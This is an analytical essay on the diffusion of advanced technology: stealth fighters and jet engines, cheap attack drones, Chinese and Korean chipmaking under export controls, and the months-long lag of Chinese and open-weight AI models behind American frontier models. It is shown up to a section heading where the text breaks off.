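According to ITIF, the earlier version of the study found that the programme cost €11 million and returned €5.8 billion, more than 500 times as much. That cost is about €550,000 a year, which can hardly include the wages of everyone who ran the informants, let alone what factories spent on using the information. The true return was probably much lower, though it could still have been very good.

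*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report that relied heavily on the study to estimate Europe's losses from cybertheft at up to €60 billion in growth and 289,000 jobs. This extrapolates far from the study's setting, because East Germany could not freely buy Western technology and a stolen design often had no legal substitute. A modern company can usually buy a licence, hire a consultant or take the product apart, so it gains less from stealing.

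## Stealth fighters, jet engines and cheap drones

The American F-22, a stealth fighter designed to shoot down other aircraft, entered service in 2005. China followed with the J-20 in 2017, but the J-20 was still the weaker aircraft, even though China had stolen American design data and received technology from Russia, Israel and others. Iran's Shahed-136, a much cheaper long-range attack drone, spread far faster. It became publicly known in 2021, and by mid-2023 Russia was making its own version.

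Andrea and Mauro Gilli offer the best-known explanation for slow diffusion. They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying the best ones saves little time or money.

### The complexity thesis

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the Gillis argue that an imitator has an advantage only if it can acquire the necessary skills and equipment fairly easily and get the know-how before the weapon goes out of date. They think industrial countries met both conditions before the First World War, but that growing complexity has since made both much harder to meet.

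Their evidence that military aircraft have become more complex is mostly counts of parts, lines of software and engineers. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the newer F-35 had 5.6 million. Fifty engineers designed the first stealth aircraft, the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

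Problems in a machine can grow faster than its number of parts, because any part may interfere with any other. A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but some do in ways that are hard to foresee. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli gives the example of a perfect component that corrodes because of the metal next to it.

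Software has the same problem. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) describes 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate, but at that rate the F-35's software would contain about 33,000 defects.

Civilian industry used to supply much of what an imitator needed. Car makers could switch to making aircraft and tanks in the First World War, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on one. Gilli and Gilli think such switches rarely work now, because hardly any civilian product demands the same precision as advanced weapons. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its low visibility to radar.

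Another of their examples is the quiet propeller of American submarines. The Soviet Union learned how to make it from a spy ring run by John Walker, but no Soviet milling machine could cut the metal accurately enough. The example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because a follower can sometimes buy what it can't make. In the early 1980s the Soviets bought suitable machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

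Know-how is also spread over more people. Samuel Slater knew most of what he needed to run a spinning mill, but an engineer who defected from the F-35 project would know only a small fraction of what it takes to build the plane. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost all the people who knew the process had left.

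Stolen files have similar gaps. In the Gady interview, Mauro Gilli points out that they may be out of date, omit how to produce a material, or contain instructions that make no sense to someone who wasn't there when the designers chose them.

Counts of parts and lines of code show how much there is to get right, but not how hard that is with modern tools, which have also improved. Gilli and Gilli reply that tools still need experienced users, and mention a problem with the F/A-18 fighter that computer models failed to predict and engineers had to solve through testing. In 2019 they expected machine learning to have the same limits. Comparing how long imitators took to copy many weapons over many decades would test the thesis more directly, but the article has only two main cases.

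### Imperial Germany and China

The Gillis chose cases in which China should have had an easier task than Germany. Germany's economy grew 88% between 1890 and 1916, while China's grew 3,092% between 1991 and 2017. German military spending doubled, and China's rose about tenfold. The German navy had little access to British know-how and ignored much of what it did have. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999.

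Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany matched HMS Dreadnought within three to five years, while China had not matched the F-22 after about twenty. They also mention Japan, which tried to imitate both foreign battleships and foreign fighters. In 1905 its navy used mostly British-built warships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in much of high technology and had made weapons with the United States for decades, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was modelled on and cost at least twice as much.

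According to the Gillis, the J-20's faults include features at the sides and rear that make it easier to detect by radar and heat. It also has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which help keep an aircraft stable but reflect radar from the front. The Gillis see the canards as a sign of poor design, and suggest in The Diplomat that China may have chosen them because of problems with flight-control software.

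Their estimate of the time and money copying saved is the weakest part of the case. They say the J-20 took about twenty years, starting in the late 1990s, which is roughly as long as the F-22 took. But The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) puts the start of development in 2006 or 2007, which would mean the J-20 took only ten or eleven years. The later date may mark the start of full design work after years of research, and the F-22's twenty years may include such research too. They calculate a saving of 14% to 20% per aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16% to 30%. Neither range includes development costs, where stolen designs ought to save the most.

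The comparison may also apply different standards to the two followers. Germany's first dreadnoughts had heavy guns all of one size, like the British ship, but kept the old piston engines, and a German battleship with turbines took nearly six years to appear. China similarly put the J-20's airframe into service first and left the new engine for later. If the engine is set aside in both cases, China took 12 years to field a comparable airframe, about four times as long as Germany took for its ship. This still supports the thesis, but less dramatically than comparing a quick success with a twenty-year failure.

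CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* reports that aviation experts were generally surprised at the time that China had developed an aircraft as advanced as the J-20 so quickly. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official quoted in The Aviationist, believes that espionage made the J-20 better than it would otherwise have been, and the Gillis don't dispute this.

### Why jet engines are hard to copy

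Modern fighters use turbofan engines. A fan sends some air around the engine's core and some into it. In the core, a compressor squeezes the air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the fan and compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same engine weight. In the best engines, the gas reaching the first turbine blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal.

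The blades survive the heat because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out of tiny holes, and because a ceramic coating insulates the surface. Spinning also pulls them outward with enormous force, and under that load, hot ordinary metal stretches and cracks along the boundaries between its many small crystals. Manufacturers avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy. They draw a ceramic mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal hardens from one end, where a narrow spiral passage lets only one crystal through.

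An engineer with a captured turbine blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but can learn little from it about how fast the mould moved, how the temperature varied along the mould, or how the maker kept the ceramic core that forms the cooling channels from shifting. Manufacturers learn these things largely by scrapping bad blades.

A copied engine can also reach the right thrust but wear out too soon. In 2004 China broke its licence agreement with Russia for the Su-27 fighter to build its own version, the J-11. Gilli and Gilli report that the Chinese engines at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Su-27. To lengthen an engine's life, engineers have to run it, take it apart, see what failed and try again, and stolen drawings do little to shorten that process.

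China spent about $22 billion on an engine for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The advanced engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers had reportedly still not found the main cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet* quotes Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military, calling the metallurgy of fighter engines a "bottleneck".

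China's engines lag further behind than its aircraft do. *China's Fighter Aircraft Development*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, dates China's WS-10A engine to 2005. Its usual American counterparts, the F100 and F110, entered service in the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, so the lag was 20 to 30 years. The WS-15 is China's equivalent of the F119, the engine in the F-22. The F-22 first flew with the F119 in 1997, and a J-20 reportedly first flew with two WS-15s in 2023, 26 years later.

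### The critics and the Gillis' answer

Robert Farley, the military analyst who had questioned the Dreadnought comparison, wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that if the Gillis are right, the advantage of having a weapon first may be growing, whereas most scholars had assumed it was shrinking. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains responses to the Gillis' article from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, along with the Gillis' reply.

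Farley accepted that the argument held for stealth but doubted that it applied to most weapons. In his next column for The Diplomat, he suggested that precision-guided munitions would have been a better modern comparison because they rearrange existing technology, much as the Dreadnought did. China seems to have mastered these munitions. He also thought that the spread of cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether governments choose to spend resources on them.

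The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that differences between kinds of innovation explain why one weapon is harder to copy than another in the same period. Their own claim is about change over 150 years, which they think is large enough to outweigh those differences. They added that the F-22 was partly a rearrangement of older technology. Its radar reflection was about that of a metal marble, compared with a golf ball for the F-117, and its engine developed ideas from the 1970s.

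That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't address the point about missiles. The Gillis' theory is about matching the best weapon in the world, and a country that wants many adequate missiles may not need to do that.

Farley also objected that the article says little about the arms trade, in which the seller may hand over production technology willingly. China's experience with Russia partly supports his point. China's J-15 and J-16 fighters derive from Russian aircraft, and Russia could not prevent the copying. According to Asia Times' *Chinese tech theft frustrates Russians* (2019), Russia insisted that China buy in bulk, because an order for a few samples suggested that the buyer meant to take them apart. It also asked for guarantees and royalties. None of this worked well, and China's share of Russian arms exports fell from 60% in 2005 to 8.7% in 2012, partly because Russia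 worried about copying.

USNI News' *China's Military Built with Cloned Weapons* (2015) cited such cases as evidence that copying saves China time and money. But the copies had serious limits. The J-15, a carrier-based fighter, has engines so weak that it has to take off with half its fuel or half its missiles. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an improved version of the aircraft it had already copied.

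Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that stealth had spread remarkably slowly. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and the F-117 entered service in the 1980s, yet by 2019 no other country had a bomber like the American B-2 or a fighter like the F-22. Having the second-best stealth may also give little advantage if small flaws let an enemy detect the aircraft from further away, though they allowed that tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for this.

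The barrier is older than stealth, however. Sirrs (2020) observes that few countries apart from the United States, Russia, France and Britain have successfully developed their own jet fighters. Many others tried but ended up buying jets instead.

### What China had fielded by 2026

China has improved on the position the Gillis described. At its main air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display had Russian engines. The Washington Times (2022) reported that, according to Chinese state media, the two J-20s at the 2022 show were the first with engines made in China. Those engines were still not the WS-15.

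As far as outsiders can tell, China's J-20 fleet has grown more than the aircraft's quality has improved. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'* cites a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies that J-20s would come to outnumber American F-22s. Outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at around 300 by 2025, against fewer than 200 F-22s. By then, American factories had also built more than 1,200 F-35s for the United States and its allies.

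China's second stealth fighter, the J-35A, debuted at the 2024 air show. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, pointed out how much it resembles the F-35, according to Defence Security Asia's *Stolen Wings?*. In 2025 China showed a naval version taking off from its newest carrier. The F-35 entered service in 2015, so the lag was around ten years, only slightly shorter than the J-20's.

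Two new tailless Chinese aircraft were seen flying on the same day in December 2024. A few months later the United States chose a design for its next fighter, the F-47, and planned a first flight in 2028, but it had reportedly been flying experimental versions for years. Photographs can't settle who is ahead because, as Andrea and Mauro Gilli warned in 2018, the sensors and software that matter most are invisible from outside.

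China may have become good at large-scale systems integration, which the thesis says is the hardest capability to acquire. The analyst quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) thinks that some of China's anti-stealth technologies are unproven or limited, but that its air defences are formidable because they combine data from radars, passive detectors and satellites in shared command centres. This system is not a copy of one American weapon, and no major war has tested it.

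So far the thesis has held up on timing, with lags of ten years or more for aircraft and over twenty for engines. The Gillis explicitly said they were not predicting that China could never catch up.

### The Iranian drone

Iran captured an American stealth drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, in 2011 and later displayed what it called a copy. Gilli and Gilli found no evidence that Iran had reproduced anything except the frame, and the model on display had no landing gear.

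The Shahed-136 was a much less ambitious project. It weighs about 200 kg and carries an explosive charge to coordinates set before launch, using satellite navigation and largely commercial electronics. Its small piston engine drives a propeller and is reportedly a copy of a German engine for light aircraft. Most estimates put its price in the tens of thousands of dollars. The dates below are for public sightings, so the actual dates may be somewhat earlier.

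| Step | Date | Time after the drone became known |
|---|---|---|
| The Iranian drone becomes publicly known | 2021 | – |
| Russia first fires it at Ukraine | September 2022 | 1 to 2 years |
| Russia is making its own version | Mid-2023 | About 2 years |
| The United States shows a similar drone, LUCAS | July 2025 | About 4 years |
| The United States deploys LUCAS in the Middle East | December 2025 | Nearly 5 years |

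Russia's short lag partly reflects a willing seller, since Iran supplied drawings and kits to assemble. The American version, made without Iran's help, is better evidence of how complexity affects diffusion. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, developed LUCAS, reportedly after studying a captured Shahed. The United States could presumably have done this years earlier, but it had not wanted a cheap drone. Farley calls this discretionary diffusion.

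In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away. He thought drones were too vulnerable and that most countries lacked the communications networks to use them. He mainly meant American-style drones flown by remote pilots. Shaheds don't need pilots, and their users can afford to lose most of those they launch. In one night in September 2025, Russia sent about 800 drones, including decoys, against Ukraine. Horowitz and Schwartz argue in *Stealth and Scale* (2024) that precise weapons are now much more widely available to weak powers and cheap enough to use in large numbers.

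Countermeasures in Ukraine have taken from weeks to years. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, because Russia had learned to jam it. Ukrainian assessments describe a similar fall over months. New hardware has taken longer. Ukraine shot down Shahed attack drones with guns and missiles from the start, but cheap interceptor drones came into wide use only in 2025, nearly three years after the first attacks. Russia began guiding small drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, and Ukrainian units were using their own within about a year.

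### Whether complexity explains the difference

Complexity explains much of the gap between two years for the drone and more than twenty for the fighter engine. A drone's piston engine has to run only once, for perhaps half a day. Gilli and Gilli note in The Diplomat that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, but Shaheds would still be worth launching if one in ten failed. Much of the difficulty of copying an advanced weapon comes from removing the last few faults, which the maker of a disposable drone doesn't need to do.

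The two cases also differ in who was willing to help and how many customers wanted the weapon, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. Nuclear weapons also fit that explanation poorly. They are harder to make than drones, but Farley puts them among the weapons whose spread depends on choice, and the Soviet Union took only four years to follow the United States.

The drone is cheap, requires little reorganisation, spreads quickly and gives its first user only a brief advantage. None of the main cases in Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory had this combination. Iran gained Russia as a customer, but within five years American forces had a similar drone within range of Iran.

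## Advanced computer chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, began producing 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018. Five years later, a mass-market phone used a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, TSMC's closest Chinese counterpart. SMIC has stayed roughly four to six years behind TSMC for more than a decade, although its chips have improved greatly. Samsung, in South Korea, was about four years behind the leaders in memory chips when it started in 1983, and caught up around 1990.

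### Process generations and lithography

A process generation, or node, is a set of manufacturing steps that lets a factory make smaller transistors than before, so a chip can do more work with the same area and electricity. Companies name generations after ever shorter lengths, such as 7 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), but the names no longer match the chip's dimensions. On SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, neighbouring transistor gates are 57 nm apart. The lithography expert Chris Mack says node names "almost have no meaning" (Tom's Hardware, *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*). Engineers instead compare processes by the number of transistors per square millimetre.

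Factories print each layer of a chip by projecting a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, a step called lithography. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines in one exposure.

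A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. Mack says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when a pattern needs four or more. The exposures also have to line up with each other, so each extra one adds a chance of spoiling the chip. Designers can leave more space around each feature to allow for errors, but then fewer chips fit on each silicon wafer.

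An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that gives off EUV light. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of these machines, which cost about $250 million each. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001 and the first commercial chips made with EUV to 2019.

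### The lag at each generation

The TSMC dates below are for the start of volume production. SMIC publishes little about its newest processes, so outsiders date them by taking apart products that contain chips made with them.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 nm (14 nm at SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm, first chip | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
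| 7 nm, mass-market phone | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 6 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | Not by mid-2026 | Over 3 years |
| 2 nm | 2025 | Not by mid-2026 | Too early to tell |

The third version of SMIC's 7 nm process, N+3, reached customers in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, a phone chip designed by Huawei. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from a teardown. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3, slightly more than the 108 million it found on TSMC's N6 process.

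SMIC's N+3 process, which Huawei was using in 2025, has about the same density as TSMC's N7+ by published estimates. TSMC began volume production of N7+ in 2019, with Huawei as its only customer, so the lag by this comparison is six years. Comparing N+3 with TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in late 2020, suggests a lag of five years, but N6 came out after TSMC's denser 5 nm process.

Huawei's designers make up for some of this. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, but it uses much more power. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts.

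### First chips and good yields

SMIC's first 7 nm chip, in 2021, was a tiny one for mining bitcoin. Small chips are a good way to start because a factory can make them at a profit while its process still has many faults. A simple model shows why. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the yield is about

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. The table compares a mature process with a poor one. The defect rates are only illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

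| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miner | 0.2 cm² | 98% | 90% |
| Phone chip | 1.4 cm² | 87% | 50% |
| Large AI chip | 6 cm² | 55% | 5% |

Real losses are smaller than this because manufacturers can rescue many faulty chips by switching off the broken parts. Still, a process that is good enough for bitcoin miners can produce too many defects for AI chips, so the lag to a company's first 7 nm chip is a poor guide to when it can make large ones cheaply. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

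### Money, controls and ways round them

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and added about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is a little under $100 billion, roughly what TSMC alone invested in plants and equipment from 2023 to 2025. Local governments and state banks have added much more, but nobody outside the government has a reliable total. The funds mostly buy shares in companies, so the state may get some of the money back.

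In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. The American government restricted Huawei's suppliers in 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2022 it imposed broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government later restricted some of the better DUV machines. Since 2024, American controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need.

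The policy on finished chips has gone back and forth. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, could sell its H200 chip to China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a halt in those shipments and a rule of 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in third countries.

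SMIC has relied on people who know its rivals' methods. Liang Mong-song, who had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then an executive at Samsung, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and the industry widely credits him with taking the company from 28 nm to 7 nm. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a common claim that SMIC's second 7 nm process closely copies TSMC's.

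SMIC also bought as many DUV machines as it legally could, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Other companies got around the controls on finished chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer, Sophgo, after a TSMC-made part turned up in a Huawei AI chip. Outside estimates put the number of such parts at over two million.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China differ widely. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, claim that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there, which would be around a million H100-class chips. A few months earlier, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* called the quantities modest.

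### A Chinese EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering, and two people familiar with the project said the work would have been nearly impossible without them. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. The team takes parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates dismantle and reassemble components while a camera films each desk.

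China's prototype fills most of a factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it, largely because the team could not obtain mirrors as good as the Zeiss mirrors ASML uses. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. If the Chinese team makes working chips in 2030, it will have taken five years, but making them with a prototype is much easier than making chips that a factory can sell at a profit.

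In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says produces 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that ASML's early machines had sources of 10 or 11 watts between 2007 and 2012, which would put Langdao about 14 to 19 years behind. The gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to have measured the light where the plasma makes it, before the machine's mirrors absorb some of it. The company also didn't switch the source on at the show.

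*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, who suspects that Chinese announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese lithography machine, which relied on the older DUV light, being used in mass production. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that a state-owned company has since begun making a more advanced DUV machine, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML began selling machines of this type in the mid-2000s, about twenty years earlier.

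### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of five. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the American government to expect Huawei to sell a million AI chips in 2025, while the Commerce Secretary told Congress that all of China could make only 200,000. Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China, so it had a reason to make Huawei look strong. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, puts Huawei's shipments at about 1.5 million in 2026, twice its 2025 figure.

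Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch thinks that figure might stay around 1% until 2028.

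China also has limited capacity to make advanced chips. Fifteen Chinese AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 60,000 in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a lower figure for the whole country, under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within two years. The estimates may count different things, such as installed machines and finished wafers.

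### South Korean memory chips

In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to make DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. The company had made simple chips since the 1970s, but none nearly as difficult to make. It licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron, a small American firm that needed money, and bought manufacturing know-how from Sharp in Japan. It also opened a laboratory in California and staffed it with Korean engineers who had worked for American chip companies. These engineers worked with a team in Korea and trained its members.

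Samsung had a working 64-kilobit DRAM chip by the end of 1983, about four years after the leaders. By the usual accounts, its lag shrank to about two years for the 256-kilobit chip, one year for 1 megabit, six months for 4 megabits, and close to zero for 16 megabits, around 1990. In 1992 Samsung became the world's largest seller of DRAM.

Just as Samsung started selling its early chips, the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from several dollars to well under one. Intel gave up making DRAM in 1985, and Samsung's chip business had lost well over $100 million by 1987. Samsung also had to pay Texas Instruments to settle a patent suit. The rest of the Samsung group covered the losses, helped by cheap credit that the South Korean government steered to large companies, and Samsung kept building factories. It was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up memory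 prices and that a shortage followed in 1988. Samsung reportedly earned back everything it had lost during that shortage.

Samsung had advantages that SMIC lacks. It could buy the newest equipment from the same American and Japanese suppliers as its rivals, and American firms were willing to license designs to it. Memory was also easier to catch up in, because a memory chip repeats the same small pattern millions of times and customers can swap one company's chip for another's. Hyundai also entered the memory market in 1983, but without a licence, and had a harder time. It tried to develop its own chips in California but ended up buying designs from others.

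South Korea is now among the countries that lead China in memory chips. Ahmad and Wagner found chips from the Chinese company CXMT in some of Huawei's 2025 phones and judged them about as dense as a generation of chips that Samsung introduced in 2019.

### Catching a moving target

Soviet computer makers stayed behind IBM partly because they copied no faster than it invented. If a follower's lag is *D* years at the start, and over the next *T* years the follower covers *H* years of the leader's history, the new lag is

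*D* + *T* − *H*

In the seven years from 1983 to 1990, Samsung covered about 11 years of its rivals' progress, roughly 1.6 times their pace, and closed a four-year lag behind them. SMIC took eight years to get from 28 nm to a 7 nm phone chip, one year longer than TSMC had taken. Its lag behind TSMC therefore grew from four years to five, even though it was fitting several times as many transistors into the same area.

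Samsung could move faster partly because it started on each new generation before it had finished the last. SMIC has to spend much of its effort getting more out of old machines. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with the next version of its own process, but expect this step to be harder and take longer than the last.

The same thing is happening with AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 of Huawei's best chips would have amounted to 5.3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. Epoch's figure for 2026 is under 4%, although Huawei expects to ship twice as many chips. The two estimates use different methods, so the fall may not be real, but doubling output has not been enough for Huawei to gain much on Nvidia.

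Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of transistors. It aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre of chip package by 2031. Using the same counting method, Ahmad and Wagner calculated 460 million for a stacked chip that the American company AMD planned for 2026.

### Whether controls lengthen the lag

Huawei's chips are the clearest evidence that export controls slow China down. In 2020 its best phone chip used TSMC's 5 nm process. Five years later, its newest one used a less dense process from SMIC. The people who described the Shenzhen project to Reuters also said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. Mack doubts that anyone could make 3 nm or 2 nm chips economically without EUV, so the controls may hold China back more as TSMC advances.

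Others argue that controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise have won. SMIC used only 68% of its capacity in early 2023 but about 94% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In a survey of Chinese technology executives, firms planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local products from 30% to 46% within a year. SMIC is also licensing its 7 nm processes to another Chinese manufacturer on government orders, so future controls would have to reach more than one company. Industry observers cited by Ma (2026) in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* think the shift to domestic chips is now irreversible whatever Washington does.

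Those sales figures are weaker evidence than they look. SMIC's co-chief executive said that most of the surge came from supporting parts such as power-management chips, which don't need the newest processes. China also launched its national chip fund in 2014, years before the main controls, so it would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway. The controls probably made that effort larger and more urgent.

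SMIC was already four years behind when it could buy almost any machine except EUV, so the controls can't explain the whole lag. They probably explain why the lag has since grown to five or six years instead of shrinking. Replacing foreign machines could still help China later, since a country that makes its own lithography machines can't lose access to them. But Chinese lithography machines are much further behind than Chinese chips, and analysts cited by UDN expect China to take at least ten years to match today's EUV machines.

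## Frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

Chinese factories make chips about five years behind the best, but most estimates for 2026 put Chinese AI models only four to eight months behind the best American ones. These estimates rest mainly on the test scores of models that outsiders can use, so they may understate the leaders' advantage.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs but keep the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) make most of the strongest open-weight models. In 2026, open models' lag behind closed ones was therefore roughly China's lag behind the United States.

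### Measuring a lag in months

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For a given day, they take the best open-weight model available and count the time since the last date on which no model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

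The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better". Because scores have margins of error, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can pass. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

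The gap in points fits the longer estimate of the lag better. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should mean a gap of about five points. Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of eight points, or a little over six months of progress at that rate.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6's gap to the best model grew from about six points to nearly eight. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had reached 60.

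Epoch finds a longer lag when it compares countries. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The difference from the open-weight figure is probably due in part to Meta, an American company that made many of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024.

### What government testers found

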